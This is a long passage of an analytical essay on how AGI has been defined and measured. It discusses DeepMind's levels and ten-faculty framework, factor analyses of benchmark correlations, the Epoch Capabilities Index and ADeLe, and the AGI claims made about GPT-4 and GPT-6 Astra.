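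Google DeepMind's scheme has five levels of performance above zero but only two of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and prefer five levels of generality. With only two, a program that could do most of an office clerk's work might well get the same generality rating as one that could also teach, compose and diagnose.

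### What supported the label "Emerging AGI"

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, and Emerging at most others, including mathematics. That made them Emerging AGI overall. Under the paper's own rules, such a rating requires a list of cognitive tasks, people's scores on each one, and the chatbots' scores on the same tasks. Morris and colleagues present none of these. They call their ratings approximate and say that an unambiguous classification would need a standard set of tasks, but they write that "we do not propose a benchmark in this paper".

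The paper's ratings of the chatbots were probably right, but an informal rating can be far from what the rules require. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But Expert means the 90th percentile of skilled adults, presumably people who can draw. Doing better than most of the general public wouldn't even show that a system was Competent.

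Deep Blue's placement is much better supported, because chess players have ratings and Deep Blue beat the world champion. The grid works well for a single activity in which thousands of people already compete under fixed rules. To fill in the general column the same way, researchers would need comparable rankings for a large sample of the mental tasks people do.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Morris calls the framework "a very practical, empirical definition". The article points out that the paper doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish human skill levels for comparison. Morris replies that finding the right tasks is still "an active area of research". The definition is empirical in that it concerns observable performance, not whether a machine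 really has a mind. But ChatGPT's placement in the framework wasn't based on measurements, and nobody could have shown it to be wrong without an agreed set of tasks.

Even with a set of tasks, the pass mark would be unclear. Suppose testers choose 100 tasks and a system reaches the median of skilled adults on 95 of them. That is "most" tasks, as Competent AGI requires. It may also be the "very high percentage" that Morris and colleagues expect a system to need, though they hesitate to name a figure. But they also write that testers can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, and the other five tasks may be of that kind.

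Morris and colleagues compare their levels to the standard levels of driving automation. A car's level depends mostly on which parts of the driving it does itself, and an engineer can usually tell this from its design. But nobody can tell from a language model's design how its essays would rank among those of skilled adults.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) classes DeepMind's paper among "purportedly deflationary" accounts of AGI, which start from neutral-sounding aims such as a common language for comparing systems. "Purportedly" seems fair, because the tasks in DeepMind's framework are supposed to be ones that people value. Somebody has to choose those tasks, and the choice will affect which systems count as Competent.

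A September 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but left the 2023 placings unchanged. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) listed the levels among the available frameworks but still concluded that there was "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

### Ten faculties, offered as a hypothesis

In a 2026 paper, Burnell and colleagues try to supply the missing measurements. Eight of their ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. An appendix divides the ten into a much longer list of abilities, from telling colours apart to negotiating.

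Burnell and colleagues "hypothesize" that the ten faculties capture the key capabilities a system needs to be both highly general and highly capable. They predict that a system with a significant weakness in any one of them will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. This improves on most definitions of AGI because the prediction could turn out to be false.

Burnell and colleagues draw on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models. This lets them include abilities that factor analysis misses, such as the knowledge that objects still exist when out of sight. But this literature doesn't provide a rule for deciding what to include. The appendix cites research for nearly every ability, but the citations mostly show that psychologists study it, not that general intelligence requires it. Colour vision is on the list, yet colour-blind people are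 no less intelligent. They accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, so they presumably don't regard every entry as essential.

Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties, like the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues, is meant for judging what a system accomplishes and not how, but it doesn't entirely keep to this. The entry on reasoning says that automatic pattern matching wouldn't typically count. But if two systems give the same correct answers to every logic puzzle, a test of what they accomplish can't show that only one of them is reasoning. The list also includes generating internal thoughts as an ability, though the paper acknowledges that this may be impossible to evaluate.

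### How the measurement would work

Researchers would first give a system a large set of tasks, each meant to isolate one ability. The test items should stay private so that developers can't train on them. Some tasks should be easy for people but hard for machines. The formats should vary, since a system may do well on multiple-choice questions because of a quirk in how they are built. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results, which matters because Google DeepMind has a stake in the outcome. When it launched an institute in September 2026 to study what comes after AGI, it said that AGI was close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

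People would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing efforts, including Chollet's and that of Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and "lack robust comparisons to human performance". The complaint about human comparisons is fair to Hendrycks and colleagues, who never gave their full set of tests to well-educated adults. It is less fair to ARC Prize, which launched ARC-AGI-3 the same month with a baseline from about 500 members of the public, although for only one kind of task. The complaint also applies to DeepMind's own levels, and to the 2026 paper itself until somebody collects the human data.

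Burnell and colleagues say the human sample should be large and demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. They chose adults with this much schooling because real-world tasks require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop by adulthood and improve through education. They don't give a sample size or name a country, though high-school graduates in one country may do better on some tasks than those in another.

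This sample also changes what a percentile means. Suppose the sample has 1,000 adults, 50 of whom can program, and a system writes better code than all 950 non-programmers and 10 of the programmers. It beats 960 people, which puts it at the 96th percentile of the sample. But the levels compare a system with adults who have the skill, and in that group it is only at the 20th percentile and doesn't qualify as Competent.

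The last step is to plot the share of people that the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten can match at least half of the people in the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system may not match half of the people in all ten at once, because somebody with a worse memory than the system may have better social skills. If people's scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would equal or beat only about one person in eleven in all ten. Likewise, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten, so most of the human sample would fail this standard. A system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would have a much stronger claim to match most people, since no more than one person in ten could beat it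 in even one faculty.

Burnell and colleagues don't specify which profile would count as AGI, so their framework has no threshold for critics to call arbitrary. It also has no total score, so nobody has to decide whether memory matters as much as reasoning. But combining the scores on many tasks into one score for each faculty still requires weights. Simple averaging gives more weight to whichever ability has more tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item-response models, which estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker, may work better.

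They also want every score to come with a measure of its uncertainty, which the 57% for GPT-5 lacks. They identify three main sources of uncertainty: poorly designed tasks, tasks that don't measure the intended faculty, and the randomness of AI systems, which can give different answers to the same question. Repeating a test many times would reduce the uncertainty from randomness, but it wouldn't help if a supposed test of attention really measured reading.

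Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools from several tests, whereas Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues argue that outsiders often can't separate a model from the software around it, and that results for the bare model wouldn't represent what people use. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on that software, as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. They require, at minimum, that the human participants get the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but they recognize that if both sides can search the internet for the date of a battle, the test no longer measures memory in either of them.

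### Hypothetical profiles and real results

The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and the human scores beside them are also hypothetical. As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a ten-faculty profile of any real system.

On 17 March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced that the company would offer $200,000 in prizes for new tests through a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The contest covered learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They saw the largest gaps in existing tests for these five faculties, so half of the list lacked good tests when they published it.

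One of the winning entries, for executive functions, was a set of simple turn-based games called Turn Bench. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by one of its two designers, describes a game in which the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, and a good player may have to drop the original plan. One model, Claude Haiku, spent five in-game days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It continued building even after writing that this had been "a critical mistake".

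Five people tried the games and found them trivial, which is encouraging, but five people are far from a large, representative sample. The designer also doubts that a score shows a model's full ability, because models perform differently when the prompt changes. It is unclear whether success at the games carries over to real work. Decades of research link people's results on various tests to professional success, but according to the post, little such research exists for language models.

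Researchers from Google and the University of Washington have produced real profiles, but with different tests. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted parts of the Wechsler scale, a standard adult IQ test, for six models from 2024 or earlier. Clinical psychologists scored the answers against human norms. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory. In perceptual reasoning, which involves pictures and patterns, all but one scored below the 1st percentile.

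The working-memory result shows that naming a faculty isn't enough, because one model family can look exceptional or very weak at it depending on the test. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the six models, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, a slightly earlier version, two marks out of ten for working memory. The Wechsler tests use short strings of digits and letters, while Hendrycks and colleagues' tests include questions about long films.

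For newer models, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote 428 harder questions, with sequences of up to 1,600 items to remember. They scaled the scores against other models, not people, so the results show that Gemini models improved a great deal between versions 1.5 and 3.1, but not how any of them compares with humans. The results also don't cover faculties such as social cognition.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released another test, which Kelly (2026) announced in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Kelly also co-wrote the ten-faculty paper, but this test has a different purpose. Its 544 prompts check whether a model answers simple everyday questions correctly every time, not just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The ten-faculty framework treats variation between attempts as noise around a system's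 true ability, but for someone who relies on the answers, a model that gets an easy question right nine times out of ten is less capable than one that always does.

### Two expert lists compared

Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both started from psychology and both ended up with ten items, but the items don't match:

| Domain in *A Definition of AGI* | Nearest place in DeepMind's list |
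|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory |
| Reading and writing | Perception; generation |
| Mathematics | Reasoning; problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning; problem solving |
| Working memory | Executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning; memory |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory |
| Visual processing | Perception |
| Auditory processing | Perception; generation |
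| Speed | Not a faculty, but measured for every faculty |
| No separate domain | Attention |
| No separate domain | Metacognition |
| No separate domain | Social cognition |

The two groups disagree less about speed than the table suggests. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want testers to measure it throughout. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognize a hazard in time to respond. Whether speed is listed as a faculty matters only when the scores are added up, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

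Hendrycks and colleagues also require a system to generate images and video, while Burnell and colleagues leave out image generation, which they mention as something that AI systems can do and humans can't.

Attention is harder to justify as a requirement for machines. Burnell and colleagues define it as focusing cognitive resources on what matters, and consider it critical for a system with limited resources. A machine with far more resources than a person might not need to be so selective. Testers could still check for the effect of attention by adding irrelevant facts to a problem and seeing whether the answers get worse. If the answers don't get worse, it hardly matters whether the system ignored the extra facts or processed them all.

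*A Definition of AGI* covers metacognition mostly through its penalty for made-up answers, which it counts under memory retrieval. A model that invents a date has failed both to retrieve the right one and to recognize that it couldn't. Turn Bench's designer suggests measuring the second failure with bets. If a model gains one point for a right answer, loses four for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining to answer, it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Its choices then show how well it can judge its own limits, without relying on the confidence it reports.

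Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system can work out what somebody else believes, but Burnell and colleagues have a whole faculty for social cognition, which includes cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. For this faculty, their prediction about real-world failure is partly true by definition, because a system that negotiates badly will fail at negotiating, which is a real-world task that most people can do. Experiments aren't needed to establish this and couldn't refute it. Whether negotiation belongs in general intelligence depends on what the concept is for.

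The prediction is more informative about faculties that are supposed to help with other tasks. Suppose two systems do equally well on every test in *A Definition of AGI*, but one is much better at recognizing when it might be wrong. Researchers could give both a few hundred invoices to process, some of them ambiguous. If that system asks about the ambiguous invoices while the other guesses and gets them wrong, then something important is missing from the paper's shorter treatment of metacognition. If their results are the same on this and many other jobs, listing metacognition as a separate faculty adds little.

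Researchers can also take an ability away from a machine and see what else fails, which they can't do with healthy people. ARC Prize came close to this when it tested GPT-6 Astra in two set-ups. The model scored 37 points lower without its reasoning from earlier moves. In a related method, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave models algebra puzzles with the same mathematics in words and in pictures. The models improved much faster on the written version, so a low score on the picture version needn't mean that a model can't do the algebra. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to show how each of the ten faculties relates to performance in practical work.

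## Defining generality by how test scores correlate

Hendrycks et al. and the Google DeepMind researchers each listed abilities first and then looked for tests. Critics of such lists often want researchers to start by giving many AI systems many different tests, then use the scores to determine whether there is a general ability. Psychologists have studied people this way for more than a century.

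### Spearman's g

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests correlates positively, the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between two human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The general factor, g, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in people's scores. Researchers have found similar factors in orangutans, dogs and deer.

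Psychologists still disagree about what g is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes "psychometric g", a statistical summary of scores, from "psychological g", a single capacity that is supposed to cause them. Psychometric g is like a consumer price index, which summarizes many prices but doesn't cause them. Psychological g would be like a weak car battery, which causes dim headlights, slow wipers and a quiet horn. A positive manifold could arise with or without a single cause. Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, argued that it would appear if each test drew on many small mental processes and any two tests shared some of them. Others think that abilities help one another grow, as reading builds vocabulary.

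To apply the method to AI, researchers replace people with models and mental tests with benchmarks. Gignac and Szodorai proposed that AGI should refer to the positive manifold rather than to human-level ability. Under their proposal, even quite weak models could have general intelligence, just as psychologists find g among low-scoring people as well as high-scoring ones. Unlike most definitions of AGI, this one can be tested now, and it would fail if the correlations turned out to be zero.

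### A small example

Suppose six models take two tests:

| Model | Released | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 2023 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 2025 | 70 | 80 |
| E | 2025 | 80 | 90 |
| F | 2025 | 90 | 70 |

The average is 55 on both tests. Multiplying each model's two distances from the average (for A, −35 × −25 = 875) and adding up the results gives 3,550. The squared distances add up to 4,150 on each test, so the correlation is 3,550/4,150, or about 0.86.

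Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variance. For two tests with a positive correlation r, this first component captures (1 + r)/2 of the variance, which is 93% here. That share could be mistaken for evidence of a powerful general ability, but it comes entirely from the 2025 models being better at both tests. Within each year the correlation is −0.5, so models that are better at mathematics tend to be worse at writing.

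The share of variance that the first component explains also depends on the number of tests. It would be 50% for two unrelated tests and 25% for four, so a high percentage from a handful of benchmarks is weaker evidence of a common factor than the same percentage from many.

### Ability or achievement?

Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 language models listed on the website Hugging Face in March 2024 and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

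Both figures are higher than in people, but this needn't mean that models are more general. Models don't get tired or distracted, and some of the tests had thousands of questions, so the scores contained less noise. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human battery, with nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac checked the noise explanation by looking only at the six shortest tests, where the average correlation fell to 0.63. They note that even the verbal parts of a standard IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so the similarity of the tests doesn't seem to fully explain the models' higher figures.

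They had expected to find the structure of CHC theory, with g above four broad abilities, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. They found one smaller factor instead of four, and it combined knowledge with reading. This is some evidence against Hendrycks and colleagues' assumption that human categories carry over to machines, but it isn't strong, because two of the three reasoning tests were really mathematics problems.

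Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or only achievement. Chollet argued that a high score can come from preparation as well as from the ability to learn. A language model may have trained on something close to the test, so a strong general factor might mostly measure how much useful text each model had absorbed. More tests of the same kind wouldn't settle whether the factor is intelligence or achievement, since achievement in different school subjects correlates too.

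### Bigger and newer models

In the six-model example, release date produced the general factor. It could have a similar effect in the real data, and two researchers have tried to remove that effect.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that scores on 19 reasoning tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. Bigger models tend to do better on all the tasks. After Kearns subtracted the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48. In a conventional factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns considers this factor largely a stand-in for size.

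Leading companies now rarely publish the size of their models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. Zhu took scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and found 96 model configurations with results on all 12 benchmarks, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance before adjusting for date and 59.6% after. With only 96 configurations, this drop is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. Zhu had decided in advance that a drop of at least 15 points would count as confirmation, and reported the 14.9-point drop as a failure.

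It isn't obvious that size and date should be removed, though. If a bigger network is better at everything, size may be a cause of general ability rather than a distortion of it. Adjusting runners' times for how much they had trained would similarly hide much of the effect of fitness. Zhu accepts that the part that tracks release date includes real progress. The adjusted figures show only that abilities still go together, though less closely, among models of similar size or age.

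Zhu's results also bear on economic definitions such as OpenAI's. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. They didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had chosen beforehand. At least on this leaderboard, economic benchmarks would rank models much as academic ones do, even though the two kinds of definition sound very different.

### Did the general factor fall?

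Krakauer's study is smaller but covers a longer period, with 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores are missing. Krakauer says that 42% of the table is filled, but the paper's count of 246 scores in 546 cells gives 45%. Only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks. For these models, the first component explained 90% of the variance, or 77% after Krakauer subtracted the trend over time. All ten correlations between pairs of these benchmarks remained positive, whereas a few correlations between tasks in Kearns's data became slightly negative after the adjustment for size.

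Krakauer's bolder claim is that the general factor rose and then fell as companies began to specialize their models. It rests on four benchmarks and four periods:

| Period | Models | First component | Second eigenvalue, as printed | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
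| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

An eigenvalue measures how much variance a component captures, where one unit is the variance of a single test. A common rule is to keep any component with an eigenvalue above one, because it captures more variance than a single test. Krakauer applies this rule and finds hints of a second ability in the first and last periods.

The printed numbers can't be right, however. With four tests, the eigenvalues must add up to four, but in the last period the first component's 64% share comes to 2.56, and the second eigenvalue of 1.88 brings the total to 4.44. The printed values appear to be too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, and Krakauer's appendix gives the smaller values for the two middle periods. After the correction, the first period no longer passes the rule. The last period still does, but it has only four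 models, and Krakauer concedes that its second factor can't be confirmed statistically.

The fall to 64% is just as fragile. Krakauer shuffled the scores to see what chance would produce. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component's share reached 64% or more in about one shuffle in twenty. The last period has only four models, so chance would produce such a share much more often, and we can learn almost nothing from that period's figure. In a separate comparison on five benchmarks, with seven models in each of the two middle periods, the share fell from 92% to 77%. That is better evidence, but adding or dropping a single unusual model could change the result a lot.

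Correlations can also fall because scores are near the maximum, as the leading models' scores were on some of these benchmarks by late 2024. When every model scores between 88% and 93%, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers correlations even if no model has specialized.

Krakauer also removed the first component. Seven of the ten correlations were then negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But the arithmetic nearly guarantees a negative average. If you subtract a model's average from its five scores, the remainders add up to zero, so they can't all be high at once. With five tests that count about equally, the correlations between remainders will average roughly −0.25 whatever the models are like. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off between abilities, though the positive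 correlation that remained between competition mathematics and graduate-level science may still be meaningful.

### One ability or many

The research group Epoch AI keeps a large collection of benchmark results and finds a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and almost as high, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

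Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of similar data. The first component captures about half the variance. The second is only borderline significant and has Anthropic's Claude models at one end. These models were good at computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic was thought to be aiming for.

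The article offers two explanations for the large first component, which match the two readings of g. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so a developer who improves it raises them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so companies pay to improve each one separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The article counts the Claude component as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

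Researchers who can train a model could test this more directly by training it on one skill and measuring the effect on skills left out of the training. Correlations between the test scores of finished models can't replace that experiment.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers only creativity, in six domains, and a general factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance in its results for 83 models. That factor remained after a statistical adjustment for reasoning ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, but takes this partly as a sign that existing benchmarks repeatedly measure the same thing. The number of factors also varies between analyses. Zhu cites one by Ryan Burnell and others that found three factors, and one by Aviya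 Maimon and others that found eight. The two analyses used different models, benchmarks and rules for deciding how many factors to count.

### Predicting performance on new tasks

If a general ability is real in any practical sense, it should help predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't been tested on. It would be of limited use if it only summarized old scores.

The best-known measure of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

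expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate C at 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula gives predicted scores of 17% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. Because all benchmarks share one scale, the method can compare models that never took the same test. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They admit that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity.

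They then compared the index with "time horizons", a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is encouraging, but both measures rise steadily with release date, and any two things that improve every year will correlate. Using the index to predict office work would also require separate evidence that time horizons predict office work. Reynolds warns that combining two well-supported findings doesn't always produce a well-supported conclusion, since the second study may concern different systems or conditions from the first.

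Zhu ran a stricter test by hiding one of the leaderboard's economic benchmarks at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A single number, the average of the eleven, accounted for 77% of the variation, and a profile of three factors accounted for 81%. The profile did better than the average with linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Keeping the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors made the test easier.

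You can't tell from an average score which questions a model will get wrong. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ADeLe, a system that rates the questions themselves on 18 scales. The scales run from 0 to 5 and above, and most of them are for abilities and areas of knowledge. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half of the questions right.

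One small model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It scored 90.5% on school mathematics problems that typically demand level 2, but 13.3% on olympiad problems that demand around level 4 or 5. Both benchmarks are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, so reporting either score alone would have been misleading.

Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict whether each of 15 models would answer a given question correctly. They scored these predictions by the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

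| What the predictor had not seen | ADeLe's result |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Entirely new tasks | 0.81 |
| Entirely new benchmarks | 0.75 |

A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions scored 0.79 on new tasks. ADeLe did only slightly better, but its scales are easier to interpret. ADeLe's predictions become less accurate as the material becomes less familiar, and real work is presumably less familiar still. The 15 models are also old by now (the strongest was OpenAI's o1), and all the tasks used text.

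ADeLe's scales are another list chosen by experts, so the charge of assertion applies to them too. The difference is that Zhou and colleagues compared them with other ways of classifying the questions, and report that none predicted as well. In a later article, the ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of categories matters little as long as researchers check what the categories predict. If so, several quite different lists might pass the same test, and passing it wouldn't show that any one of them was the correct list of what intelligence consists of.

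### What correlations leave open

The studies agree that models that do well on one existing benchmark tend to do well on others, and that some of this correlation remains after adjusting for size or date. This partly answers the complaint about arbitrary weights, because when scores correlate strongly, most sensible sets of weights give nearly the same ranking.

But ranking the models doesn't show how close they are to AGI. If every score in the six-model example were 15 points lower, the correlation would still be 0.86, because correlations don't depend on how high the scores are overall. A group of models that were terrible at everything could therefore have a perfect positive manifold. Krakauer suggests that claims about a model approaching AGI should be claims about "its benchmark correlation matrix", but no individual model has such a matrix, because the correlations describe differences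 within a group.

Correlations can't show which abilities belong on the list either. Factor analysis misses abilities that all models or all healthy adults share, and the ADeLe Team points out that it also misses abilities that every model lacks. In the spring of 2026, the leading models all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. With almost no differences between scores to analyze, an analyst might well have dropped the test as uninformative, although it measured something that ordinary people could do and the best models couldn't. A test that correlates poorly with the rest may be irrelevant to general intelligence, or it may measure what the other tests miss.

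A threshold for AGI also has to come from outside the correlations. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the Epoch Capabilities Index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. These anchors are harmless, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, but no number on the scale means AGI. Researchers could give people the same benchmarks and mark their scores on the scale, but they would still have to choose which people to test.

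## Two declarations of AGI: GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026

Correlations between test scores can't show when a system has become AGI, so people decide for themselves and announce it. Researchers at Microsoft did this, with some hedging, for GPT-4 in March 2023. They stated a definition of intelligence but had no systematic test for it. The chief executive of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI made the same kind of announcement about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. There were plenty of test scores by then, but neither executive gave a definition that the scores could be checked against.

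### The definition with 52 signatures

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, who had early access to GPT-4, concluded in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023) that it could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of AGI. They took their definition of intelligence from a public statement that 52 researchers signed in 1994. A few weeks after the paper appeared, Bjarnason (2023), in *Linda Gottfredson*, pointed out that Gottfredson had written that definition and cited a page about her from the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights group that monitors extremists.

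*Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) called intelligence a "very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. Gottfredson later published an account of how she collected signatures for the statement.

In the autumn of 1994 there was an angry public dispute about *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, much of it over the book's claims about race and IQ. Gottfredson, a professor of educational psychology, thought many critics were misrepresenting the research and offered *The Wall Street Journal* an essay. An editor turned it down but agreed to consider a short statement signed by 10 to 15 experts if she could deliver it within two weeks. She drafted 25 conclusions, asked half a dozen leading researchers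 to check them, and faxed the result to academics in several fields. They had until five o'clock that Friday to reply and could not change the text.

| Response | People |
|---|---|
| Signed | 52 |
| Declined because the statement did not represent the mainstream | 7 |
| Declined because they did not know enough to say | 11 |
| Declined for other reasons | 30 |
| Not reached by the deadline | 31 |
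| Total invited | 131 |

Of the 27 people who explained why they wouldn't sign, only 11 disagreed with the content, and four of those rejected the idea of general intelligence. Another 14 seemed to agree with the statement but disliked its wording, its publication in a newspaper or the prospect of a public fight. So the definition probably had wide support among the people she asked. The signatories included Raymond Cattell and John Carroll, whose work underlies the CHC theory.

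But the definition was the first of 25 conclusions that experts had to accept or refuse together, and many of the others concerned heredity and race. The statement reported different average IQs for different racial groups, and said most experts thought that environment was important in explaining the gaps but that genetics could be involved too. Mainstream science now regards a genetic explanation of those gaps as discredited. The definition does not mention race, so someone can accept it and reject the statement's other claims. Bubeck and colleagues could still have chosen another definition, since Legg and Hutter had collected 71. The 52 signatures show what a group of experts found acceptable in one week of 1994, which is weak evidence that the abilities in the definition are the right ones to look for in a machine.

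### How the researchers judged GPT-4

According to Gottfredson's second conclusion, intelligence tests measure intelligence in this sense well. Bubeck and colleagues adopted the definition but not the tests, and mostly invented their own problems, such as proving in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers or drawing a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams. There was a good reason to invent problems, since GPT-4's training data was less likely to include them than the questions in a published test. But the same people chose the problems and judged the answers, and an outsider can't tell how GPT-4 would have done on a different selection. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal.

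"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also acknowledged that GPT-4 fell short of the definition. GPT-4 was weak at planning, and it arguably couldn't learn from experience, because it could pick things up during a conversation but the model itself didn't change afterward. Hendrycks and colleagues later agreed about this gap, giving GPT-4 zero out of ten for long-term memory storage.

It is unclear whether a system with five or six of the seven abilities counts as intelligent. The phrase "among other things" leaves the list open, and Gottfredson set no minimum for any ability on it. She didn't need one because she was describing a quality that everybody has to some degree, but whether a machine counts as intelligent depends on where the minimum is set. The word "sparks" makes the claim even harder to refute, since GPT-4 could have failed many more problems and still shown a few sparks.

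### Was AGI already here in 2023?

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued without qualification that AGI had arrived. They pointed out that language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate.

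Agüera y Arcas also argues that training on one task, predicting the next word, should produce a general system, because predicting the next word of any text requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Some people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but he thinks that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

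Separating breadth from skill is useful, but the two can't be entirely independent. A program that answered every request with a random sentence would respond to every task, and nobody would call it general. Some minimum skill is necessary, so the problem of choosing a threshold remains. Morris and colleagues set such a minimum for their Emerging level, where they placed the chatbots of 2023. Their disagreement with Agüera y Arcas is therefore mostly about whether to call these systems "AGI" or "Emerging AGI".

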